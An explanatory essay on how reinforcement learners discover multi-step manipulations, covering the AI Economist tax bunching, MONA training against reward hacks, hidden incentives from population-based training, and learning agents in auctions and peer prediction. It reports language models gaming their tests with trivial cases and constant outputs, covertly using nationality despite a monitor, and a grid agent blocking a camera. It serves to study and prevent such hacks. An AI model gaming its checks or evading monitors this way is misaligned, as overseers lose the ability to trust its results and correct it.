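In a simulated economy, learners found a manipulation that takes more than one round to work. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train workers to gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. A second program learned to set income tax rates, and the workers learned to lower their tax by varying their incomes from one tax period to the next. A revised version of the paper (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes high earners who moved work, and so income, between years so that more of it was taxed at low rates. The researchers did not see this under a progressive schedule modelled on US federal income tax.

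The gain depends on having tax rates that fall somewhere as income rises. Take an invented schedule that charges 50 percent on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10 percent on the rest, and ignore the redistribution of the revenue:

| Income in the two years | Tax in the two years | Kept in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 | 100 |
| 0 and 200 | 0 and 60 | 140 |

If the rates are reversed, 10 percent and then 50 percent, the steady worker keeps 180 coins and the one who bunches income keeps 140, so neither has a reason to bunch. The planner in the 2021 version learned a schedule that was neither progressive nor regressive, with high rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low rates on those between 160 and 510.

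This manipulation would be impossible in a one-year simulation, because there would be no other year to move the income to. With two years, the worker gives up 50 coins of after-tax income in year one and keeps 90 more in year two, so a learner that counted only the current year's income would never move it.

The discount factor in the experiments was 0.998 per step, and a tax year lasted 100 steps. A coin received a year later therefore counted for 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82 percent of a coin now. The 90 extra coins were worth about 74, more than the 50 the worker gave up. At a discount factor of 0.99 they would have been worth about 33, and the same trick would not have paid. (The actual workers also valued each additional coin less as they grew richer and disliked labour, which this calculation leaves out.)

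Whether a learner can reach the trick in small steps depends on where it starts. If the worker earns 100 coins a year, moving even one coin's worth of work leaves her better off, since it costs her 0.5 coins after tax in year one and brings her 0.9 in year two. If she earns 80 coins a year, she must move more than 20 before her total tax falls, because until then both years' incomes are taxed at 50 percent. Random variation between busy and slack years presumably produced some larger shifts for the real learners to build on.

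The workers might never have found this manipulation through random exploration alone. Most actions take effort and few earn coins, so untrained workers who act at random do worse than those who do nothing. Zheng and colleagues warn that without help the workers could learn to stay idle, so they phased in the penalty for labour first and then taxes. Training with taxes ran for about a billion steps. The workers also received the current tax rates and their progress through the tax year as inputs, which must have made the timing easier to learn. The result shows that ordinary training can find a manipulation spanning several tax years, but not that it would do so without this preparation.

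### When exploration isn't random

The low value of the ten-move exploit depends on the learner choosing every later move by coin toss. A learner that already has some idea of what to do might instead make each of the nine remaining moves correctly with probability 0.9. The exploit's expected reward after the first move is then 3 × 0.9⁹, or about 1.16. The intended work yields at most 1, so one step of search finds the exploit. At a probability of 0.8, the expected reward falls to 0.40, and a learner that succeeds at the intended work at least half the time would still miss the exploit.

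The effective horizon can also be calculated for a learner with prior knowledge, because GORP can finish its episodes with any exploration policy instead of random actions. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO in 82 environments from policies pretrained on human data or similar tasks, and report that the recalculated effective horizon accurately predicted the change in training time. The effective horizon therefore depends on both the task and the starting policy, so a designer can't apply a figure calculated for random play to a learner with prior knowledge.

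Language models are the extreme case, since pretraining gives them informed guesses about nearly every move. A model that chose uniformly among 100,000 tokens (the units in which it writes) would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. He et al. prove their theorem for uniformly random play, but the training method they build on it relies on the pretrained model to guide the search.

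Some solutions are hard to find even with prior knowledge. *POPE* (2026) describes attempts to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on hard problems. Several standard methods for encouraging more varied token choices made only a few of the problems solvable and made the model's output increasingly random. Adding easier problems to the training set didn't help either, because the strategies the model learned on them didn't carry over to the hard ones.

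## Limiting the training horizon to prevent multi-step reward hacks

In the earlier sensor example, blocking the sensor is worth up to 1.9 in total, compared with 1 for the intended work. But if each action is credited only with the reward from its own step, the agent would learn only from the initial loss of 0.1 when it blocks the sensor. A designer who trains an agent this way can therefore remove the incentive to block the sensor without knowing that the trick exists.

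Farquhar and colleagues turn this idea into a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacks, which they distinguish from single-step ones. In a single-step reward hack, the agent receives a high reward for one undesired action. In a multi-step reward hack, it earns a high total reward by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary for that total.

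A step ends when the agent receives either a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. A chatbot's whole reply is therefore one step, and flattering the user in that reply is a single-step hack. Bidding less than an item is worth to the bidder in a sealed-bid auction also takes one step, as does ranking a rival insincerely low on a ballot. Moving income between tax years takes at least two steps.

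### The objective and the incentives it leaves

Short-sighted training alone would often produce a useless agent, because nothing would reward it for preparing. The method, called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), therefore adds an overseer's forecast of how useful each action will be later. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected value of [γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

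where the sum runs to the last step, T. MONA looks for the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to her.

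Suppose the overseer in the sensor example expects a benefit of 1 from the intended work and none from blocking the sensor. The agent then compares 1 for working with −0.1 for blocking, so it works. It would block the sensor only if the overseer rated blocking more than 0.1 above working.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if controlling it directly could get the agent a higher payoff. When an ordinary agent chooses aᵢ, it has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to step T. A MONA agent has one only over the current state (which in their model depends on the action), the immediate reward and the approval.

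The proof uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Everitt and others showed earlier that an agent has a control incentive over a quantity exactly when a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts in its objective. In ordinary training, the action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on, and each state affects a reward that counts. Under MONA, the later rewards don't count, so no such chain passes through the later states.

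This argument holds only if, in the actual training process, no later reward influences which behaviour is strengthened and no later state influences the approval. Even then, the agent has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is.

### Writing tests and reviewing loans

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the two that used a language model, both methods gave identical rewards, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

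In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code earned a reward for the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers measured the code against high-quality tests that were not used in training.

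In ten runs with each method, ordinary training reached higher measured rewards, but the resulting code did worse on the separate tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the code returned its input. Later in training, the model settled on code that returned a constant. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It sometimes wrote trivial tests too, but passing them did not increase the reward for the step in which it wrote them.

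The approval in this experiment gave very little guidance, because ten copies of a correct test scored as well as ten different ones. The model presumably kept writing varied tests under MONA because it already tended to and training didn't discourage it. A model that started out writing trivial tests might have kept doing so. The starting point was also unusual, since the researchers had to prompt the model to act as a "bad programmer". Otherwise it solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

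The second environment was a loan review. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any discussion of nationality. In the invented data, cash flow agreed with the rewarded decision 70 percent of the time and nationality agreed with it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one cost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

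0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

Over five runs, MONA reached roughly this level. Ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor imposed almost no penalties on either. To check the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. This sharply lowered the ordinarily trained model's score but not the MONA model's.

The monitor may not have taught the model to hide its use of nationality. In one experiment, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for discussing nationality. The model still used nationality without openly mentioning it. The researchers suspect that it already tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

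A further check showed that the loan hack changed during ordinary training. The researchers had an untrained copy of the model decide on the rewritten applications. Early in training, this copy did nearly as well as the trained model, so the rewriting accounted for most of the performance. Later, the trained model did much better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate its two steps. The researchers acknowledge that the early version of the hack needed little coordination and was closer to a single-step hack. MONA still prevented it because the reward came one step after the rewriting that produced it, and this delay matters more for MONA than whether the hack requires coordination.

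### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Episodes last at most 50 moves, so the extra moves reduce the reward by at most 0.50, and getting the second box in always increases the total.

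The researchers could vary the optimisation horizon, which is a setting of the training method, whereas the effective horizon measures how much search a task needs. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent did not learn to block the camera. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more starting positions but also failed at the task less often. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

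In another variant, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. This is encouraging for designers who want horizons longer than one step, but they would have to guess the length of the shortest hack in advance.

The simulated overseer had an unrealistic advantage. The researchers calculated her approval from a reward that subtracted 1 for the second box, so her forecasts already reflected that pushing in both boxes was wrong. Removing the approval helps separate its effect from that of the short horizon. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval. This suggests that the short horizon, not the overseer's inside knowledge, was the main reason the agent avoided hacks.

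The researchers repeated the comparison with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, and averaged ten runs of each method. They also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned this behaviour in about as many steps as it needed to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. So MONA can remove a hack the agent already uses, as well as keep it from discovering one.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) uses Farquhar and colleagues' released data to give final rates for the PPO comparison, and adds a pilot with a less reliable overseer.

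| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (released data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer (Heath's pilot) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the published contrast but are not an independent rerun of the PPO training. For the third row, Heath trained two simple classifiers on sample episodes, one to estimate the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

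The agent hacked in none of its episodes, but it did the intended thing in only 11.9 percent of them. It was mostly failing at the task, and as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might make the agent competent, or it might bring the hacking back. The experiment was one author's small-budget pilot, mostly with a single run per configuration, and the best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, and somewhat better evidence that a useful learned overseer is hard to build.

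### When the approval depends on outcomes

Letting the overseer see what happens after an action can improve her forecasts, but it brought reward hacking back when Farquhar and colleagues tried it in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each rewritten application, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use nationality. It only had to exploit the frozen copy's fixed habits, so it didn't need to coordinate with its own later decisions.

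The sensor example shows why this happens. If the overseer plays out the rest of the task, finds that blocking leads to a reward of 2 and bases its approval on that, blocking is again worth 1.9, compared with 1 for working. The agent's objective no longer includes the later reward directly, but still includes it indirectly through the approval.

Farquhar and colleagues list ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

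| Where the approval comes from | What it rules out, or what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | Rules out plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Rules out plans whose value she can't see |
| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders may foresee the high reward from a hack without saying that it is a hack |
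| She finishes the task herself and reports her reward | The agent may steer her into completing a hack unawares |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Much the same incentives as ordinary training, except for hacks that the simulator can't reproduce |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | Identical to ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, since judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out. But this ordering rests mostly on argument, because their experiments test only a few points on it and they leave the rest to later work.

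### Hidden incentives from an outer loop

Later rewards can also influence a learner with a short training horizon when a second process selects among learners. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, several years before MONA. Their motivating example is a news recommender meant to predict what users will click. It can raise its accuracy by predicting better, or by changing its audience until the remaining users are easier to predict. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not. A recommender trained only on the current click cannot learn that driving away unpredictable users would raise its accuracy later, so that incentive is hidden from it.

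To find out which learning algorithms keep such an incentive hidden, they built a very simple test from the prisoner's dilemma, in which the agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is as follows:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. A short-sighted agent should defect. Cooperation is the failure in this test because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its later situation, as a recommender does when it reshapes its audience.

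Krueger and colleagues trained short-sighted agents, with the discount factor γ set to zero, and these almost always defected and passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning algorithms that trains many learners in parallel. After every T steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, many agents learned to cooperate, although the reward and the inner training rule were unchanged.

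If T is greater than 1, learners that cooperated earlier in the interval are better placed at its end, when the outer loop ranks them by their reward. Selection therefore favours learners that happened to invest in the future, even though their own updates ignore it.

Cooperation also appeared when T was 1, where the outer loop compares agents on only one round's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop then exploits a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too. If one of five cooperating agents, each earning 0, switches to defecting, it earns ½ in its first round of defection, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. From the next round on, the defector earns −½ because it follows its own defection, while the remaining cooperators still earn 0. The copy also earns ½ for one round and then −½. If the outer loop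 keeps replacing the worst agent with a copy of the best, the population returns to full cooperation within a few more rounds.

A control experiment fits this explanation. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only if T was greater than 1.

Another test used supervised learning, where a program learns from correct answers. The learner had to predict two random numbers that varied around zero, so its best prediction was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero in the next round, making that round easier. Ordinary training passed this test too, while population-based training often failed it.

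### A Q-learner that cooperates by mistake

An outer loop is not always necessary. Krueger and colleagues gave the prisoner's dilemma test to a Q-learner with γ = 0 that kept an average of the reward from each action and occasionally tried an action at random. It ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and such cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000.

The learner doesn't take its previous move into account, so it can't separate that move's effect on the reward from the effect of its current move. While it is mostly cooperating, an occasional defection earns ½ and raises its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher than the one for cooperating, the learner switches to defecting, earning ½ once and then −½ in nearly every round. The estimate soon drops, and the learner goes back to cooperating. In the failing runs, its estimates for the two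 actions stayed close together, at about −0.07.

These failures occurred only after a special initialisation, in which the researchers gave the learner one artificial memory of a defection that earned −½ and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without an initialisation of this kind, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little idea of how often such failures would occur in practice.

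### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, trains several learners in parallel copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then helps whichever learner arrives next and gains no advantage over its rivals. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop, and in the Q-learning test it left no learners that mostly cooperated. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

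Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender. There, showing users an article made them more interested in similar ones, and users who liked the top article used the service more. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the audience and its interests changed faster. Some of this could be because more accurate recommenders influence their users more. But among recommenders of equal accuracy, those under population-based training caused larger changes when accuracy was above 60 percent and smaller ones when it was below. Context swapping had no clear effect on these changes, probably because the copies of the environment diverged, so a learner moving between them faced a different audience each time.

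The result matters for MONA because the theorem covers only the objective for a single action. Suppose a developer trains ten agents with MONA and keeps the one with the highest total reward. If one of them happened to learn a multi-step hack, the developer will probably choose it. Picking once among ten finished agents is a much weaker form of selection than repeatedly copying the best learners during training, so the effect should be smaller. But a developer who relies on the short horizon would be wise to choose between agents on some basis other than total reward.

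### Single steps, accidents and the cost in performance

MONA does not address single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could, in the second step alone, write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues reply, with what they describe as a pragmatic argument, that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent, and they advise designers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately. This advice helps when a designer can divide a long task into short steps, but shortening the horizon changes nothing in a mechanism that collects only one report from each agent, such as a sealed-bid auction.

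The training can also produce a multi-step hack by accident, if the hack's first move happens to earn a high immediate reward or approval. A shorter horizon doesn't always mean less reward, either. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that considers one step ends up with a total of 91, while an agent that considers two ends up with −91, because the path that looks better over two steps turns out badly later. They therefore offer no general guarantee, but they consider an accidental hack much less dangerous than one that training searches for. They also concede that a model may have acquired goals of its own and could pursue a long hack that its training never rewarded, a point that goes back to Richard Ngo's 2020 argument against relying on short-sighted training.

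A long horizon doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a hack. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an environment in which two agents met in a series of auctions, each with the higher bidding limit in half of them. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny. The agents tried various forms of coordination, which raised their rewards, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, which is also how they bid under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the learning set-up and call the results inconclusive.

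The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good plans whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts first thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty finding it. In Go, this restriction would weaken the agent's play without preventing any reward hacks, because the rules define winning exactly.

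The size of the loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval for each action equals its true future value under optimal play. If the approval equals the value an expert would get by taking over after the action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it always chooses the best action according to those values, while the expert may not. Both results concern the reward as written, so they are only as useful as that reward is accurate. The overseer must also be able to forecast the values used for approval.

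Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' hacks. They would use it where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They warn that ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can make matters worse in such cases, because the agent may learn to evade detection instead of stopping the behaviour.

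## Truthful mechanisms played by learning algorithms

A learner can keep misreporting even under a mechanism where no lie is more profitable than the truth. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, no bid ever does better than a truthful one, and a bidder that improves its bid in small steps will come to bid truthfully if every relevant rival bid keeps occurring. But rivals that are also learning may stop making some of those bids. The learner then gets no further evidence that truthful bidding is better, and it can go on bidding untruthfully indefinitely.

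Kolumbus and Nisan study auctions in which this happens. Each person (the "user") states a value to a software agent, which then bids on her behalf in a long series of auctions for identical items. The values never change, and an agent never bids above the value it was given. The agents use multiplicative weights, so after each round each agent calculates what every possible bid would have earned.

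### The losing bidder stops learning

In the main example, two users have values of 1 and 0.5, say in dollars. If both agents bid truthfully, the first wins every auction and pays $0.50. In a simulation of five million auctions, the first agent won nearly all of them but paid only about $0.27 on average.

Both agents begin by bidding at random. The high agent soon learns that bids above $0.50 always win, while lower bids sometimes lose auctions it could have won at a profit. Because it pays the rival's bid rather than its own, bidding high costs it nothing extra, and it stops making the lower bids. From then on the low agent loses every auction. All its bids earn zero, so their weights stop changing, and it keeps drawing bids from the whole range between $0 and $0.50.

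If those bids were spread evenly, the average price would be $0.25. The actual average is slightly higher because the low agent won a few auctions at the start, mostly with high bids, and its weights still reflect those wins.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this always happens with two such agents and different values. An honest bid is never worse for the low agent than any other, so the probability that it bids honestly never falls below its starting level, which is 1 in 51 if bids are whole cents from 0 to 50. The high agent's lower bids therefore keep losing, and their combined probability shrinks by a constant factor at regular intervals. The sum of these probabilities over the whole run is finite, so the high agent makes too few low bids to drive the probability of any of the low agent's bids to zero. In the limit, the high agent's bids are uniform above $0.50, and the low agent still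 makes every bid from $0 to $0.50 with positive probability.

The low agent has no regret, because no fixed bid would have gained it anything once the high agent had settled. It therefore meets the standard definition of successful learning, even though it bids about half its value.

Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, extend the result to nearly all deterministic truthful auctions. They find that the low agent in a second-price auction does become truthful if it learns much faster than the high agent, by a factor that grows with the length of the series. It then settles on its honest bid before the high agent stops bidding low. But an agent doesn't know in advance whether it will be the low one. If the designers fix the learning rates before two values are drawn from the same distribution, the low agent fails to become truthful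 at least half the time.

Learners also become truthful in second-price auctions if their values are redrawn every round, because each then wins sometimes and keeps getting feedback. The problem arises when the same bidder has the highest value round after round. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that this is realistic in online advertising, where many auctions run every second and an advertiser's value may hold steady for a day or a week.

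### Misreporting to one's own agent

The low price gives users a reason to lie to their own agents. Suppose the item is worth $0.40 to one user and $0.50 to her rival. If both tell their agents the truth, her agent always loses. If she claims a value of $1, the agents behave as in the example above, so her agent wins almost every auction at about $0.27 and she makes about $0.13 on each win.

In simulations of 50,000 auctions, one user's profit rose as she exaggerated her declared value more. With a very high declared value, her agent seldom bids below $0.50, even at the start. The rival's agent then wins fewer early auctions, learns less from them, and keeps bidding close to uniformly.

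Her rival can't profit by overstating his value too. To win, his agent would need a declared value above $1, and hers would become the losing agent. By Kolumbus and Nisan's theorem, the losing agent puts at least as much weight on higher bids as on lower ones, so hers would bid at least $0.50 on average, and he would pay at least as much as the item is worth to him. The item therefore keeps going to the user who values it less, which the auction's rules are supposed to prevent.

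This is consistent with Vickrey's argument, which takes the rival's bid as given. The agent makes the same assumption when it compares its own bid with the alternatives against the bids its rival actually made. But the user chooses a number before the auctions start, and by entering a false one she can change what the rival's agent learns. She gains in later rounds, when the rival bids lower. Her agent can't discover this gain because it credits each bid only with the payoff from its own round.

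Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show that the same gap between user and agent exists beyond auctions. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each unit costs either firm 1/2. If both report this cost to their agents, each agent learns to produce 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If only one firm misreports, giving its cost as 3/8, it earns 1/32, because its agent produces more and the other firm's agent learns to produce less. When each firm chooses its best report given the other's, both report 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each. Kolumbus and Nisan also prove that even a player with a dominant strategy can gain by misreporting to her agent, if she would do better by committing to another strategy and letting her opponent adapt to it.

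In first-price auctions, users have no such reason to lie. Suppose the values are again $1 and $0.50. If the high agent bids $0.30, the low agent would have gained $0.19 by bidding $0.31, so it raises its bid. The high agent pays its own bid when it wins, so it gains nothing by bidding much more than it needs to. The bids rise until the low agent can gain almost nothing by winning, and the high agent wins at about $0.50.

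Each user then effectively faces a second-price auction in declared values, where the higher declaration wins and pays roughly the lower one. By Vickrey's argument, telling the agent the truth is a dominant strategy for each user, up to a loss that vanishes over time. The user who values the item at $0.40 would win by claiming $1, but she would pay $0.50 and lose $0.10 each time. Users should therefore be honest with agents that bid below their values, even though they can gain by lying to agents in a second-price auction, which was designed to encourage honesty.

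The first-price theorem assumes that the agents are "mean-based", meaning they rarely make a bid that would have earned clearly less in total over past rounds than another bid. It also assumes that the long-run distribution of bids converges, although Kolumbus and Nisan suspect that this second assumption is unnecessary for multiplicative weights.

Low regret alone would not be enough. Two agents with values of 1 could rotate through matching bids of 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73, with a coin toss deciding each tie. Each would earn about 0.271 per round on average, while the best fixed bid against this rotation would earn just under 0.27. Neither agent would have any regret, yet the average price would be 0.46 when it should be about 1. Programmers could write agents that follow such a rotation and switch to an ordinary learning algorithm if the other agent departs from it.

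The advantage of first-price rules also disappears when there are two advertising slots and one gets twice as many clicks as the other. If two users have the same true value, they do best when one declares as high a value as possible and the other declares 0.54 of the true value. The platform then gets 11 percent of the total value, compared with 31 percent if both users are honest. These figures come from a formula that closely matches simulations, but Kolumbus and Nisan couldn't fully derive it.

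According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the Q-learning bidders that Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated converged to truthful bids in second-price auctions but colluded on low bids in first-price ones. One of the main reasons is that a basic Q-learner updates only its value estimate for the bid it has just made. When a single item is for sale, first-price auctions earn the auctioneer more than second-price auctions from multiplicative-weights agents but less from these Q-learners, so neither format earns more with every learning algorithm. Bertrand and others have since proved that Q-learners can collude in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

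### Restoring the feedback

If the low agent underbids because it no longer gets informative feedback, the auctioneer can provide some. Aggarwal and colleagues do this with auctions in which an honest bid is strictly better than any other bid, whatever the rivals do. An ordinary second-price auction doesn't meet this requirement, because many bids often do equally well, but adding a little randomness is enough to fix this.

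As an illustration, suppose the auctioneer runs a lottery in place of one auction in 20. She picks one of the two agents at random, draws a price at random between $0 and $1, and sells to that agent if its bid is at least the price. In the original example, bidding $0.50 instead of $0.30 now gains the low agent something whenever the lottery picks it and the price falls in between:

1/20 × 1/2 × 0.20 × $0.10 = $0.0005 per auction

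This is small, but it adds up as the auctions continue, while the second-price rounds contribute nothing. Once both agents bid truthfully, the auctioneer makes $0.50 in ordinary rounds and about $0.31 in lottery rounds. Her average is $0.49, compared with $0.27 without the lottery.

The agent learns the last few cents of its bid very slowly, because bidding $0.50 instead of $0.49 gains it only about a millionth of a dollar per auction. More frequent lotteries would speed this up but would cost the auctioneer more, because in a lottery the item sometimes goes to the wrong bidder or stays unsold.

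Aggarwal and colleagues measure the cost as the revenue lost compared with a second-price auction with truthful bidders. If the auctioneer uses the same rules throughout and the agents learn at the usual rate, the loss over T auctions grows roughly as T^(3/4). If she can change the rules once, at a time fixed in advance, it grows roughly as √T, and no other schedule fixed in advance can do better. For a million auctions, these are about 32,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Without randomness, the loss grows in proportion to T.

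The better schedule starts with a randomised auction, to teach the agents to bid truthfully, and then switches to an ordinary second-price auction. After the switch the low agent again gets no feedback, but by then it is bidding truthfully, and without feedback it continues to do so.

Randomising also shrinks a user's gain from misreporting their value to their own agent towards zero, because each agent's bids now converge to the value its user declared, whatever the other users declare. The proofs assume that the agents are mean-based, never bid above their declared values, and learn after each round what every possible bid would have earned.

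### Payments outside the auction

Even an auction that keeps learners informed can't control what the agents do outside it. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), each user can instruct her agent to pay other agents depending on what they do. The other agents count these payments as part of the reward for their actions.

In a prisoner's dilemma from the paper, two learning agents normally end up defecting and get 1/3 each. If the first agent pays the second slightly more than 1/3 for cooperating, the second learns to cooperate while the first defects. After the payment, the first agent gets nearly 5/3 and the second gets slightly more than before.

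The losing agent in a second-price auction should be even cheaper to influence, because no bid earns it a profit. Paying it a cent each time it bids zero would give it a reason to do so, and the winner would no longer pay $0.27. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that making no payments is never an equilibrium in these auctions, for any number of bidders with different values. When users choose their payments strategically, they may reach an equilibrium in which the bidders keep almost everything and the auctioneer's revenue vanishes. Bidders in first-price auctions also have an incentive to pay each other, and with two bidders, the auctioneer's equilibrium revenue is low but not zero.

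These results assume that users set the payment rules and keep them fixed long enough for the agents to adapt. The paper doesn't explain how users would find the equilibrium rules. The instability is more plausible, since it requires only one user to notice that paying a rival's agent saves her money.

An opponent can also exploit a learner without paying it, by varying its own behaviour over time. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a 2018 result in which a seller facing a regret-minimising buyer can design non-truthful auctions that take the buyer's entire gain from trade. A learner is non-manipulable if an opponent could do just as well by repeating a fixed, possibly randomised, strategy.

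For a single learner, the regret-minimising algorithms with this property are exactly those with no "swap regret". Ordinary regret measures how much better one fixed action would have done over all the rounds. Swap regret also measures, for each action the learner used, how much better another action would have done in just those rounds. An agent that bids low in the mornings and high in the evenings may have no ordinary regret but still have swap regret, if a middling bid would have done better in the mornings.

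In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show that this protection no longer holds when several learners face the same opponent. Their example is an online marketplace whose owner can adapt to the pricing algorithms of many sellers. The owner may be able to exploit the sellers as a group even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret. Sellers could prevent this by sharing private randomness, but competitors may not trust each other enough to do so, and regulators often restrict what they may share.

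Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the whole group without shared randomness. However, the algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in each round, meaning a set of strategies from which no seller can gain by changing only its own strategy. No known method does this efficiently in all games. The paper proves that any efficient algorithms with the same guarantees would also provide an efficient way to compute such equilibria, which most computer scientists think doesn't exist. In practice, a patient opponent can therefore exploit several simple learners even when each of them would be safe alone.

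### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Peer prediction offers a weaker guarantee than a second-price auction. It pays people for reports that nobody can verify, such as whether a restaurant was noisy, based on how those reports compare with other people's. Honesty is a best choice only if the other people's reports are also informative.

In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) give an example in which Alice and Bob visit the same restaurants and report whether each one is noisy or quiet. Both find a restaurant noisy with probability 0.4, both find it quiet with probability 0.3, and each of the two ways they can disagree has probability 0.15. A scheme that pays them 1 whenever their reports match gives them 0.7 on average if they are honest. If they both always report "noisy", they get 1 every time and don't need to visit the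 restaurants.

The Correlated Agreement mechanism, which grew out of a 2013 proposal by Dasgupta and Ghosh, removes this advantage by subtracting a penalty for matching on unrelated tasks. In the version for a sequence of tasks, Alice's payment in each round is

(1 if her report matches Bob's on the same task) − (1 if it matches Bob's on the previous task)

Two honest reports about the same restaurant match with probability 0.7. Two honest reports about different restaurants match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, because each person finds 55 percent of restaurants noisy. The table gives the expected payments for other combinations.

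| What Alice and Bob do | Match on same task | Match on different tasks | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Both report the opposite | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| One is honest, the other reports the opposite | 0.30 | 0.495 | −0.195 |
| Both always report "noisy" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always reports "noisy" | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

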